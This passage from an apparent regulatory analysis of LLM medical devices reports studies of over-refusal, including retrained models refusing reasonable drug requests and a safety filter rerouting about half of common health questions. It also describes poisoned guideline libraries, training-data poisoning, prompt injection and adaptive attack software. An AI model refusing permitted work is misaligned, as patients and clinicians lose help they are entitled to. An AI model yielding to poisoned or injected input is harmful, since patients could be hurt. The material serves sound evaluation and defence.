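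Many manufacturers have their devices look up guidelines to make answers more accurate, which helps only if the stored guidelines are sound. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 500 patient cases, each with a genuine guideline extract and an altered copy, and asked them to pick the more trustworthy one. The models chose the altered copy in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions. They chose it most often when the alteration removed a drug warning (61.7%) and least often when it only marked the guideline as out of date (11.9%). The breakdown by alteration is less reliable than the overall figure because its counts add up to 12,002, more than the number of decisions.

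The order of the two extracts affected the results more than the choice of model did. Models picked the first extract 72.7% of the time, so they were right in 82.3% of cases when the genuine guideline came first and in 36.7% when it came second. A real device would rarely have to choose between two nearly identical extracts, so the 40.6% does not apply directly to clinics. The experiment still shows that a model cannot be relied on to detect a missing warning, so the manufacturer has to protect the library by other means, such as restricting who can edit it and checking each document against the publisher's copy.

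Poisoned training data is harder to deal with. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a study by Alber and colleagues in which replacing as little as 0.001% of a model's training data with medical misinformation increased harmful answers by 4.8%, while scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same. NYU Langone, whose researchers did the study, attributes the risk to models' dependence on unverified text from the internet. A manufacturer that rents its model can only check the device's answers against a trusted source on the topics where a falsehood would do the most harm.

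### Whether newer models do better

These experiments do not show a clear fall in failure rates over time. The only direct repeat, on GPT-5, produced a higher rate by default and a lower one with a cautionary instruction. The low rate that Ping and colleagues found cannot be compared with the 100% that Chen and colleagues found, because Ping's team asked models to judge a claim, while Chen's team asked them to write something that assumed the claim was true.

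Larger models seem to accept fewer false claims. In the *Lancet Digital Health* study, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) accepted more than 45% of false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. Models that reason step by step before answering also did better at spotting altered guidelines, with 71.2% correct compared with 57.4% for the rest. But in the sycophancy study, the model that gave in most often was a reasoning model.

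None of these experiments tested the much more capable models released in the second half of 2026. Those models may well do better, and a manufacturer that uses one should have the chance to prove it. But the GPT-5 result is a good reason not to assume they do.

### The cost of rejecting true information

A manufacturer can easily make a device accept fewer falsehoods by making it treat every claim as suspect. In the *Lancet Digital Health* study, one model appeared almost immune to misinformation because it had declined to answer in the required form. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with that study, cites a 0% score that reflected near-universal refusal rather than good judgement.

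Chen and colleagues found the same trade-off. They trained two models further on 300 illogical drug requests, with refusals as the correct answers. On new requests about cancer drugs, the refusal rate rose from 12% to 100% for GPT-4o-mini and from 30% to 99% for Llama3-8B. But the retrained models complied with only 15 and 12 of 20 reasonable requests, respectively. The researchers conclude that the training did not lead to over-rejection, since the models explained their refusals. That is too generous, because a doctor will stop using a tool that refuses a quarter of valid questions, even if it explains why. Twenty requests are also too few to measure the compliance rate well.

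Filters in a foundation model can cause similar trouble. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a safeguard sent requests related to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity to an older model. When Adiniaev and colleagues entered 500 common health questions, the safeguard rerouted 243 of them (48.6%), including 32 of the 36 about cancer. Another 21 answers stopped partway through. The researchers did not record the older model's replies, so the rerouted questions were not necessarily refused. Anthropic described the filter as deliberately conservative. If a manufacturer builds on a model with such a filter, a model it never tested could still answer about half of its users' questions.

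### A matched-pair test

A fair test measures both kinds of mistake on cases that differ in one detail. Suppose a company sells an assistant that answers doctors' questions about a hospital patient's record. In one case, a man has collapsed after a wasp sting and his serum tryptase is high. Tryptase is a real but uncommon blood test, and a high result supports a diagnosis of severe allergic reaction. The false version is identical except that the high result is for "serum lymphotase", which does not exist.

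With the true version, the assistant should interpret the result. With the false version, it should point out that it does not recognise the test, suggest that the doctor check the name, and still answer the rest of the question. The manufacturer then reports two rates:

- The false acceptance rate is the share of false versions in which the device repeats the false detail as fact, elaborates on it or bases advice on it.
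- The false rejection rate is the share of true versions in which the device disputes the true detail, refuses to answer or leaves the detail out when it matters.

Sometimes a device ignores a false detail without flagging it. This is harmless if the detail is an irrelevant test, but not if it is a tenfold overdose that the doctor needs to correct. Graders should count an unflagged mistake as a failure when it could hurt the patient.

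The two versions need nearly the same wording, or the device may spot the false one by its style. Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MedFabric*, argue that earlier tests allowed this by pairing true statements written by people with false ones written by language models. They built 646 false statements, each differing from a true one by only a word or so. Expert clinicians scored 53.3% on a measure that averages performance on true and false statements, which is little better than guessing. Test writers therefore cannot rely on a doctor's impression of what is false, so every pair needs a documented source.

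The false detail must also be detectable from medical knowledge or from something else in the record. If a record wrongly lists a penicillin allergy and nothing contradicts it, the device is right to accept the allergy.

The same design works for the other problems, as long as each hostile case has a matching legitimate case. For users who press for a wrong answer, the legitimate case is a user who correctly objects, perhaps by adding a symptom that changes the diagnosis. A device that never changes its answer would pass the hostile case but fail the legitimate one. For prompt injection, the legitimate case is a letter with a valid instruction, such as a surgeon's request to stop a blood thinner before an operation. For a poisoned library, it is a genuine new guideline that contradicts what the model learned in training.

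### A worked example

Say the company writes 1,000 pairs of true and false details, each pair about a different fact. It decides in advance that the false acceptance rate must be under 2% and the false rejection rate under 5%, both with 95% confidence. Using the same statistics as for other rare failures, the assistant may accept at most 12 of the 1,000 false details and reject at most 38 of the 1,000 true ones. The company tests three versions of its assistant.

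| Version | False details accepted | True details rejected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 400 | 5 | Fails on acceptance |
| With a strict warning to distrust unfamiliar terms | 9 | 240 | Passes on acceptance, fails on rejection |
| With a lookup in lists of real drugs, tests and diseases | 10 | 30 | Passes both |

If the regulator had asked only about false details, the company could have stopped at the second version and reported an excellent result. But that version would be close to useless in a hospital. If doctors used it on 10,000 records that each contained an unusual detail, and 100 of those details were false, it would catch 99 of the false ones but also dispute 2,376 true ones. Only 4% of its warnings would be right, and doctors would soon learn to ignore them. The third version would also catch 99 false details, but with only 297 false alarms, so a quarter of its warnings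 would be right.

Medical records contain far more true but unusual facts than invented ones, so even a modest false rejection rate produces many false alarms. A regulator might reasonably set the false rejection limit below 5% for a tool that interrupts doctors with warnings. For a patient chatbot, accepting a falsehood is usually worse than rejecting a true fact, because the patient is less able to notice the falsehood.

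As in other bench tests, the worst failures need their own limits. Here, those failures are recommending a drug that does not exist and accepting a fatal dose. Prompt injection needs a different criterion because an attacker can keep trying until something works. The company should show that a successful attack cannot do much damage. An attacker can do less harm through an assistant that can only display text to a doctor than through one that can send prescriptions to a pharmacy.

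### Where the test fits in existing law

Regulators could ask for such a test without a new law. The international risk management standard, ISO 14971, already requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning any use they did not intend but that follows from readily predictable human behaviour, deliberate or not. After the studies on sycophancy, no manufacturer can plausibly call an insistent patient unforeseeable. The standard also requires manufacturers to check whether each safety measure works and whether it creates new risks. A warning to distrust unfamiliar terms is a safety measure, and it creates a new risk, that the device will reject true details. A manufacturer that tests only the false versions has not checked for that risk. But ISO 14971 lets each manufacturer decide how much risk is acceptable, so two companies could follow it and still set very different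 pass marks.

In the United States, section 524B of the device statute has set cybersecurity duties since March 2023 for devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Manufacturers must have processes that give reasonable assurance of security, a plan to find and fix vulnerabilities after sale, and a list of the device's software components. These duties suit prompt injection and tampered guideline libraries well, because in both cases an outsider changes how the device works. They don't suit honest mistakes, and they probably don't suit an insistent patient either. The component list helps little against poisoned training data, because naming the foundation model does not reveal what the developer trained it on. Makers of exempt decision support software have none of these duties, even if their software reads the same letters and records.

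Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers fabricated and hostile inputs most completely. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people. They must also withstand outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses, including by poisoning training data or designing inputs to make a model fail. The article gives no numbers and will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. Until then, a notified body can ask for the same evidence under the MDR, which already requires risk management and protection against unauthorised access.

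The FDA's discussion paper comes closest to covering both halves of the test, because its element on staying in scope penalises excessive refusal as well as giving in to hostile input, which includes prompt injection and emotional manipulation, according to Innolitics. Confidently explaining an invented disease would fall under the element on handling uncertainty. The FDA has not proposed testing for the two kinds of mistake on the same cases. This would be little extra work for manufacturers, because the second version of a case is much easier to write than the first.

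### Do fixed tests go stale?

Published hostile cases are as open to contamination as any other benchmark. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) propose replacing fixed sets with software that attacks a model, analyses its answers and adapts. They started with exam questions that each model had answered correctly. The software then altered the questions over up to five rounds, for instance by adding distracting stories or misleading hints. The models changed 94% of their correct answers to wrong ones, and even the most robust model changed 69%. On realistic, open-ended health questions, six of the best models failed more than 70% of the time.

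Adaptive tests find weaknesses that a fixed set misses, but their failure rates are difficult to interpret. The attacking software stops only when it succeeds or runs out of rounds, and most models failed within three rounds. Three independent attempts that each succeed 61% of the time would produce a 94% failure rate. The rate therefore depends on how long the attack lasts and how effective its methods are, so a regulator could not fairly compare two devices that faced different attacks.

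The objection also applies less to honest mistakes than to deliberate attacks. Typing mistakes don't adapt to a device's defences as attackers do, so a fixed set of honest mistakes remains useful as long as its contents stay secret. Renewing the set takes little work, because anyone can invent another blood test. For deliberate attacks, regulators could ask for both a fixed set, to allow comparison, and a limited period in which an independent team tries to break the device by any means. The manufacturer would fix the weaknesses the team found before sale, and the fixed set would be easy to rerun whenever the model changed.

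### Do laboratory rates overstate the risk?

In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies that tested how medical language models cope with altered or misleading input. They judged that only 11 used situations that could plausibly arise in routine care. They considered Omar's study of invented details, Chen's of illogical drug requests and Lee's of prompt injection implausible because the researchers had deliberately misrepresented something.

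The criticism is right about prompt injection, which is by definition not routine, but that is no reason to leave it untested. It is less convincing for the other two. A device cannot distinguish a nonexistent blood test invented by a researcher from one that a tired doctor typed by mistake. A patient who does not know that Tylenol is acetaminophen could sincerely ask which is safer.

The reviewers have a point that people can misread the numbers. A model that elaborates on 66% of invented details does not get 66% of its answers wrong, because most records contain no invented details. The laboratory rate is only one factor in how many errors occur in practice. Suppose a hospital group runs the assistant on 100,000 records a year, and an audit finds that one in 200 contains a false detail of the kind in the test. Of those 500 false details, the original version of the assistant, which accepts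 40%, would pass on 200, and the version with the lookup would pass on about five.

Manufacturers should therefore have to support the laboratory rate with an audit of real records. The audit would also show which mistakes are common enough to justify more test cases. How many of those 200 falsehoods would harm a patient depends on how often the doctor notices them, which a laboratory test cannot measure.

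## Studies with patients and clinicians

Bench tests measure a device's answers, but a patient's health depends on how people use the device. Patients leave out important symptoms or misread good advice, and doctors follow wrong suggestions or dismiss correct ones. Bench tests rarely reveal these mistakes because the tester enters the whole case and a grader reads the whole answer.

### Good models, poor results

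Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much goes wrong in exchanges between a model and its users. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on how urgently each patient needed care. The researchers gave the scenarios to 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had in mind. They randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a comparison group, whose members used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

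The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when they received the full scenario directly. In conversation with participants, they mentioned one in only 66% to 73% of cases, and fewer than 34.5% of the participants' final answers included one. The comparison group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants who used the models. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases. Participants who used them did so in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the comparison group.

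Some of the loss came from missing information. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out part of what the model needed. The models also handled similar messages inconsistently. Two participants described symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

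Participants also had trouble using the models' answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were right, so their picks from the suggestions were barely better than chance.

All three models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones, which may ask better follow-up questions. These percentages are therefore weak evidence of how a device on sale today would perform. The participants were also not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or might panic. The more lasting result is that tests without human participants did not predict how people would do with the models. When the models answered 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions, in several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic where its users scored below 20%.

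Simulated patients were not much better at predicting how real people would do. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and they did badly on different scenarios. Their results also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either every time or never. Simulated patients are useful for finding faults quickly, but on this evidence a manufacturer cannot use them to show that real users will do well with a tool.

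### The FDA's five forms of clinical confirmation

In its discussion paper, the FDA accepts that benchmarking may not establish how a device will perform in real use, so it adds clinical confirmation. Innolitics lists five approaches to this, in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure. The chatbot that tells adults with new symptoms how urgently they need care can illustrate all five.

In a retrospective evaluation, the manufacturer runs the device on data from past patients. For the chatbot, these could be messages that patients sent to a clinic's advice line last year, along with their eventual diagnoses. Testers measure how often the chatbot's advice fits the diagnosis. Synthetic cases could fill gaps where real data are scarce, but they often lack the slang, misspellings and confusion of real messages. The chatbot cannot ask last year's patients questions, so the test misses mistakes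 in gathering information as well as mistakes by users. Some patients who seem from the records to have recovered may also have gone to another hospital.

In shadow deployment, the device runs in a working clinic on current patients and the manufacturer records its output, but nobody involved in the patients' care sees it. The manufacturer can compare the output with the clinicians' decisions and the patients' outcomes. It can also find practical faults, such as missing data or slow answers at busy times, without exposing anyone to bad advice. This works well for software that reads records, but badly for a chatbot, because a conversation needs someone to reply. A shadow test also cannot show whether users would have followed the advice. It has to be large, too. If one patient in 50 has an emergency, the manufacturer needs about 15,000 patients to collect 300 emergencies.

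Standardised patients are actors trained to play someone with a particular illness, as in medical school exams. They can hold a full conversation with the chatbot, so testers can check whether it asks about jaw pain, how long it takes to recommend an ambulance and whether it changes its advice when the actor plays down the symptoms. Three hundred half-hour sessions would take 150 hours of acting, which most companies could afford. But actors know their part and will mention the right symptom when asked, while real patients may not know that it matters. A manufacturer of a patient device should therefore also test its device with ordinary people who do not know the diagnosis, and record what they decide to do afterwards.

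In clinician adjudication, qualified clinicians judge the device's output on real cases. Some studies blind them to whether the output came from the device or a colleague. Reviewers can assess answers that have no single correct version, such as treatment plans, and rate how serious each error is. However, they see only what is in the record. If nobody wrote down the patient's chest pain, both the device and the reviewers will miss it. The reviewers also cannot tell whether the patient understood the advice.

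A prospective study follows new patients under a plan fixed in advance, usually with the device in use. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the device to patients or clinicians at random, so other differences between the groups tend to even out. Of the five approaches, only this one can show whether the device leaves patients better or worse off. It can still miss harms too rare for a study of its size to detect, effects that appear after it ends, and problems in hospitals unlike those that took part.

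The FDA's order suggests that each type of study shows everything the lower ones do, but retrospective data, shadow deployment and adjudication mainly test the device's output, while studies with actors or new patients can also test how people respond to it. A triage chatbot could do well on old messages and in front of a panel of clinicians without being tested for the problem that participants could not overcome in the study by Bean and colleagues. The FDA seems aware of this, since according to Wilson Sonsini it notes that the human and the AI may need to be evaluated as a team. Regulators should ask for at least one study with real users whenever a user has to act on the output. Even UpDoc, which had no clinical study, needed usability tests.

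Lenz considers all five methods reasonable and notes that they have been used for other kinds of device. She expects the statistics to be the hard part. The FDA concedes that these studies may not have enough participants to measure effectiveness in the traditional way, and asks how manufacturers should choose the outcomes and sample sizes. It also says that some devices might not need a prospective study, but does not specify which.

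### AI Consult in Kenya

Some of the best evidence on a language model in live care comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who study for three years and then work for a year under supervision. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o each time she finishes a section of them. She sees a green tick if the model finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, or a red pop-up for a serious one. She must acknowledge a red pop-up but makes every decision herself.

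*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 40,000 visits from early 2025. Penda had given the tool to a random half of the officers in each clinic. For the other half, it ran the tool in shadow mode, recording alerts without showing them. A panel of 108 physicians graded the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit belonged to. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

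Penda also ran into problems that its tests before launch had not revealed. When many officers used the tool at once, its answers became too slow to be useful. In the first month, officers who saw red alerts corrected the problem only slightly more often than officers in shadow mode, from whom the alerts were hidden. Penda made the software faster, appointed respected colleagues as coaches and told each officer how she ranked in acting on alerts. The tool's effect then grew. The study therefore measured the software combined with a coaching programme, and a clinic that buys only the software should expect a smaller effect.

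There are good reasons to discount the result somewhat. OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the study, chose the physicians and helped to analyse the data. The physicians graded notes, and a tool that reminds officers to record vital signs can improve the notes even if the care stays the same. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 grade visits. Its grades showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, so a company that relied only on a model grader would have reported a much larger benefit than the physicians found.

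*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial in 16 Penda clinics that tested whether patients did better when officers used AI Consult. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes it as one of the first trials anywhere to test this for generative AI. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the tool and analysed 9,347 patients, whom they followed for 14 days. They randomised officers instead of patients because an officer who used the tool for only some patients would apply what she learned from it to the others. This risk is real, because in the earlier study the share of visits that first triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% as officers learned to avoid them.

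Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 0.77, which favours the tool. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups drew their patients from the clinics in different proportions. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw officers who had the tool and 401 saw officers who did not, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If one clinic's patients are sicker than another's, the raw totals are misleading.

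The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more, which is fairly reassuring about common harms. The trial would have met a limit of five extra failures per 1,000 if a regulator had set one in advance. The researchers rightly point out that they had set no such limit, and that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. It recorded 27 hospital admissions and six deaths, and reviewers attributed none of these to the tool. Detecting a fall in the rate of such events from 0.4% to 0.3% takes about 110,000 patients, even in a simple design. The researchers likewise report that they would have needed more than 100,000 to detect modest differences.

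Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the trial's notes found better diagnoses and treatment plans when officers had the tool. Both Kenyan studies therefore found better decisions in clinical notes, but neither could show that patients recovered more often. One explanation is that most primary care patients get better within two weeks whatever the officer does. Another is that some benefits take longer to appear. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Nairobi officer referred an infant with a heart murmur whom she would have sent home "on any other day". She credits AI Consult for the referral, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. A 14-day count of treatment failures would probably not show that benefit.

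The earlier study took place in nearly all the same clinics and ended four days before the trial began. Some officers in the control group may therefore have used AI Consult until that week and kept the habits they had learned, which would make the tool look less useful than it is.

### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

In the Kenyan trial, officers' failure to follow good advice was a more obvious problem than automation bias, the usual worry about tools for clinicians. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the officer's choice unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Since most of the alerts were sound, most of the unjustified choices were probably failures to act on good advice. Earlier experiments that Bean and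 colleagues cite fit this pattern. Radiologists read X-rays no better with AI help than without it, doctors with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one, and in both experiments the AI alone did best.

This evidence does not show that automation bias is rare, because the experts judged only 42 of the 1,000 alerts to be unsafe or inappropriate, too few to estimate precisely how often officers follow bad advice. As devices improve, users will trust them more and check them less, but a normal trial will contain fewer wrong answers with which to measure the effect.

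A trial can show an overall benefit even if wrong advice from the tool misleads doctors. Suppose doctors working alone get 80% of cases right. With a tool, they get 92% right when its advice is correct and only 50% right when its advice is wrong. If the tool is correct 90% of the time, the doctors will get 87.8% of cases right overall, and the trial will show a clear improvement. But if the tool's accuracy falls below about 71%, perhaps at a hospital with different kinds of patients or after a bad update, the doctors would do better without it. A regulator cannot calculate that threshold from the overall result alone.

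The planted-error test for whether an exempt tool meets criterion 4 can also measure automation bias. It needs written cases, because a manufacturer cannot ethically give doctors wrong advice about real patients. Each doctor would see some cases with correct advice, some with wrong advice and some with none, assigned at random. The cases without advice show how often doctors make mistakes on their own. If 40 doctors each answered 12 cases, split equally among the three conditions, there would be 160 answers per condition. That is roughly enough to detect a drop in accuracy from 80% to 65% caused by wrong advice. The doctors should not know how many suggestions are wrong.

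One session cannot show how trust changes over time. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long-term reliance on automated reasoning could erode clinicians' skills, so it would make sense to repeat the test with doctors who have used the tool for several months.

Patients are in a weaker position than doctors because they usually cannot check the advice. One participant in the study by Bean and colleagues explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". The manufacturer of a patient device could run the same experiment with members of the public, as long as it tells them afterwards which advice was wrong.

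### What AI devices usually have to show

Few AI devices on the American market have had a trial like the Kenyan one. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) examined every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. It linked 34 of the 1,357 to registered prospective trials, although its breakdown classes four of the 34 as retrospective. Only 12 had posted results. Of the 34, three used a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to function, and 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or another substitute for such outcomes. Only nine reported results for any subgroup of patients.

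Other counts are similar. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared between 1995 and 2023. Manufacturers reported a randomised trial for six of them. They reported how they had collected their data for 305, of which 252 relied on retrospective data alone. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that manufacturers reported no clinical testing for 22.8% of orthopaedic AI devices, relying instead on similarity to an earlier device.

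The figure of three devices sounds worse than it is. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials through links in the FDA's public summaries, so they would have missed any that a summary did not mention. They also gave no comparison figure for devices without AI. More than three-quarters of the devices are for radiology, and a trial with deaths as the outcome would make little sense for software that only measures the width of an artery on a scan.

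The counts are still a good guide to what the FDA habitually accepts. That habit is easier to defend for software that reads scans, because a stored scan gives the software the same kind of input as a new one, so retrospective data can test most of what it does. A conversation depends on what the device asks and how the user replies, so stored data can test much less of what a conversational device does.

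### When to require a randomised trial

Abulibdeh and colleagues want much stricter rules. Before clearance, manufacturers would have to test their devices on stored data from varied groups of patients. Around the time of clearance, they would run a prospective study of at least 500 people in normal clinical work, and afterwards a trial at several centres that enrols at least 2,000 people and measures outcomes that matter to patients. The researchers also want the FDA to require registered prospective trials for all Class II and III AI devices before clearance.

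The best argument for such rules is that harm can go unnoticed without a comparison group. If a device raised the rate of treatment failure from 2.0% to 2.4%, it would cause 40 extra failures among 10,000 patients, and each one would look like bad luck. Recalls cover only faults that somebody notices. Even so, Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 AI devices in which 6% were linked to recalls, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. They also cite a sepsis model, widely used in American hospitals, that missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

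Manufacturers object to the cost and length of trials. Innolitics, which makes its money helping companies get such devices to market, argues that studies before sale can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue, and that they test only one model version in one population. The Kenyan trial supports the point about versions. Officers used GPT-4o with patients between April and July 2025, and the results came out a year later, when much stronger models were available. Agweyu and colleagues say their results describe one moment and are not a fixed measure of what such tools can do.

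The proposed trial is also too small. With 2,000 patients in two equal groups and a normal failure rate of 2%, it could reliably detect an improvement only if the rate fell to about 0.6% or lower. The Kenyan trial was more than four times as large and was still inconclusive. Requiring every manufacturer to run a 2,000-patient trial would produce many expensive studies with unclear results. Regulators would learn more from a few very large trials, each covering a common type of tool and perhaps publicly funded.

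Cost and delay are much weaker objections to randomised studies that use volunteers and written cases. Bean and colleagues collected their data in about eight weeks and paid each participant £2.25, or around £3,000 in total. Staff and doctors' time would have cost more, but a company that can afford to build a medical device can afford a study like this and can repeat it when the model changes. Regulators could reasonably require one before the sale of any device that tells patients how urgently they need care. For tools that advise doctors on serious decisions, they could require the experiment with deliberately wrong advice.

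Trials with ill patients should be rarer. The case for them is strongest when a device acts without a professional's approval and a mistake could kill a patient, or when the manufacturer claims that the device improves health. A manufacturer that claims only that its device improves doctors' notes should have to show that the notes are better.

If a regulator requires such a trial, developers can still update the model while it runs. Abulibdeh and colleagues call for change plans written in advance and strict records of versions, and a trial can use both. The protocol would fix the task, the users, the screen and the rules for alerts, but allow the model to change. Each new version would have to pass the original bench tests before it was used in any patient's care, and the software would record which version each patient's clinician had used. Researchers would randomly assign clinicians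 or patients to groups with or without the tool throughout the trial, so a flu outbreak or a new version would not distort the comparison. AI Consult would suit this design because Penda built it to work with any model.

The result would be an average over several versions, which is closer to what a hospital will experience than a result for one obsolete version. But an average can hide a bad version. If 20,000 patients were spread evenly over four versions, each would have 5,000, about half as many as in the Kenyan trial. Safety monitors would therefore need the power to withdraw a version as soon as serious events began to cluster.

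Bench tests are also a poor way to screen new versions, because they do not predict how people will respond. A new model might give the same advice in longer and vaguer sentences, pass every bench test, and still leave more patients unsure whether to call an ambulance. Any update that changes what users read should have to go through the short study with volunteers again before it enters the trial.

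## Labelling: what users must be told

Labelling is the main place for a manufacturer to give users its test results. In American law, labelling includes all "written, printed, or graphic matter" on a device or accompanying it. For software, this mostly means the manual and the instructions and warnings inside the app. The manufacturer must give directions that let a layperson, or a licensed practitioner if the device needs a prescription, use it safely for its intended purpose. Selling a device with false or misleading labelling is illegal.

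Regulators judge a device's safety on the assumption that users have adequate directions and warnings, so the label is part of the safety case. A manufacturer can also count a warning as a safety measure in its risk analysis. If a triage chatbot handles children's symptoms badly, the manufacturer can improve the chatbot, block users who enter an age under 18, or write "adults only" in the instructions. The risk management standard ISO 14971 and the EU's MDR both rank these options in that order, with safer design first, protective measures second and information for users last.

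### What the FDA asks for

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that includes a long list of what their labels should cover. The manufacturer would state that the device uses AI and explain what the AI does. It would describe the inputs, what the output means, how much of the task the software automates, and how the model was built and with which data. It would also report the study sites, sample size and acceptance criteria for its tests, and give the results with confidence intervals for the whole population and for important subgroups.

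Manufacturers should disclose known limitations even if they are not serious enough for a formal warning. For example, if the training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, a doctor would want to know this when the model suggests that diagnosis. Patients and carers who use a device should get separate material written at a suitable reading level.

The FDA also suggests a model card, a short summary of a model's purpose, performance and limits. It recommends sections that readers can expand on screen, because research has found these easier to understand. The card is optional, and developers often leave such cards incomplete. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 17.4% of model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had a completed section on bias, risks and limitations.

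The FDA announced the guidance as "not for implementation at this time", and it was still a draft on 2 October 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The agency has made finalising it a top priority for the next 12 months, along with drafting separate guidance on generative AI. Until the labelling guidance is final, manufacturers must follow the general labelling rules but can ignore the list.

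The FDA received 46 comments on the draft. In *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance* (2025), Eglovitch reports that a manufacturers' association thought the labelling advice duplicated existing guidance, while the American Medical Association welcomed it and urged the FDA to finish it. Two industry groups also wanted the FDA to limit the guidance to deep learning, which would still cover language models because they are a form of deep learning.

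The bigger problem is that the FDA wrote the list mainly for software other than language models. Its suggested measures include sensitivity and specificity, which suit a program that answers "disease" or "no disease" but not one that writes a paragraph of advice, which can name the right diagnosis and still leave out a necessary test.

### What Europe requires

Under the MDR, the instructions for use must cover the device's intended purpose, its performance and any remaining risks that users need to know about. If laypeople use the device, the manufacturer must also explain when they should consult a health professional. EU countries can require the instructions in their own languages, but a translation does not show that the manufacturer tested the model in that language.

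Article 13 of the AI Act also requires the instructions for high-risk systems to give the system's accuracy and robustness, foreseeable circumstances that could endanger health, and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The instructions must explain how people should oversee the system and list any changes the manufacturer planned at the time of the first assessment. These duties will be binding when the article applies to medical devices from August 2028, but they are less specific than the FDA's draft, which calls for sample sizes and confidence intervals.

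Article 13 also has a gap for patient tools. Its instructions are for "deployers", which the Act defines to exclude people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A hospital that offers a chatbot to its patients is a deployer, but a woman who downloads the same chatbot at home is not. She must rely on the instructions required by the MDR and on a separate article that requires providers to tell people they are dealing with an AI system.

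### What a language model's label should add

A language model will usually answer questions that its manufacturer never tested, including questions in other languages. The label therefore needs to list the tested languages and populations, and the tasks that are out of scope. It should identify the foundation model and its date, because a test result applies only to the version tested. The manufacturer should also give error rates by severity, report how the device handled fabricated inputs and explain how users will learn of updates.

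The specimen below is for an invented triage chatbot, and all its figures are invented.

| Item | Specimen text (invented) |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Uses a language model to tell adults with a new symptom whether to call an ambulance, see a doctor within two days, book a routine appointment or look after themselves |
| Do not use for | Children, pregnancy, a mental health crisis, or starting, stopping or changing a medicine |
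| Version | Chatbot 2.1, built on a foundation model fixed on 1 September 2026 |
| Tested with | 3,000 written cases and 600 volunteers aged 18 to 84, in English and Spanish only |
| Missed emergencies | 4 of 1,000 emergency cases (true rate probably under 1%); three of the four were diabetic ketoacidosis |
| Less serious delays | 30 of 1,000 cases that needed a doctor within two days |
| Needless alarms | 120 of 1,000 minor complaints sent to hospital |
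| With real users | 24 of 300 volunteers who were given an emergency decided to wait |
| False information | Accepted 8 of 1,000 invented details and disputed 35 of 1,000 true ones |
| Updates | The app announces each change of model before the next conversation and shows the new test results |

The chatbot missed 0.4% of emergencies in the written cases, but 8% of the volunteers decided to wait, because some left out symptoms or misread the advice. If the manufacturer published only the 0.4% figure, the tool would look twenty times safer than it was when people used it.

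### Whether models still give warnings

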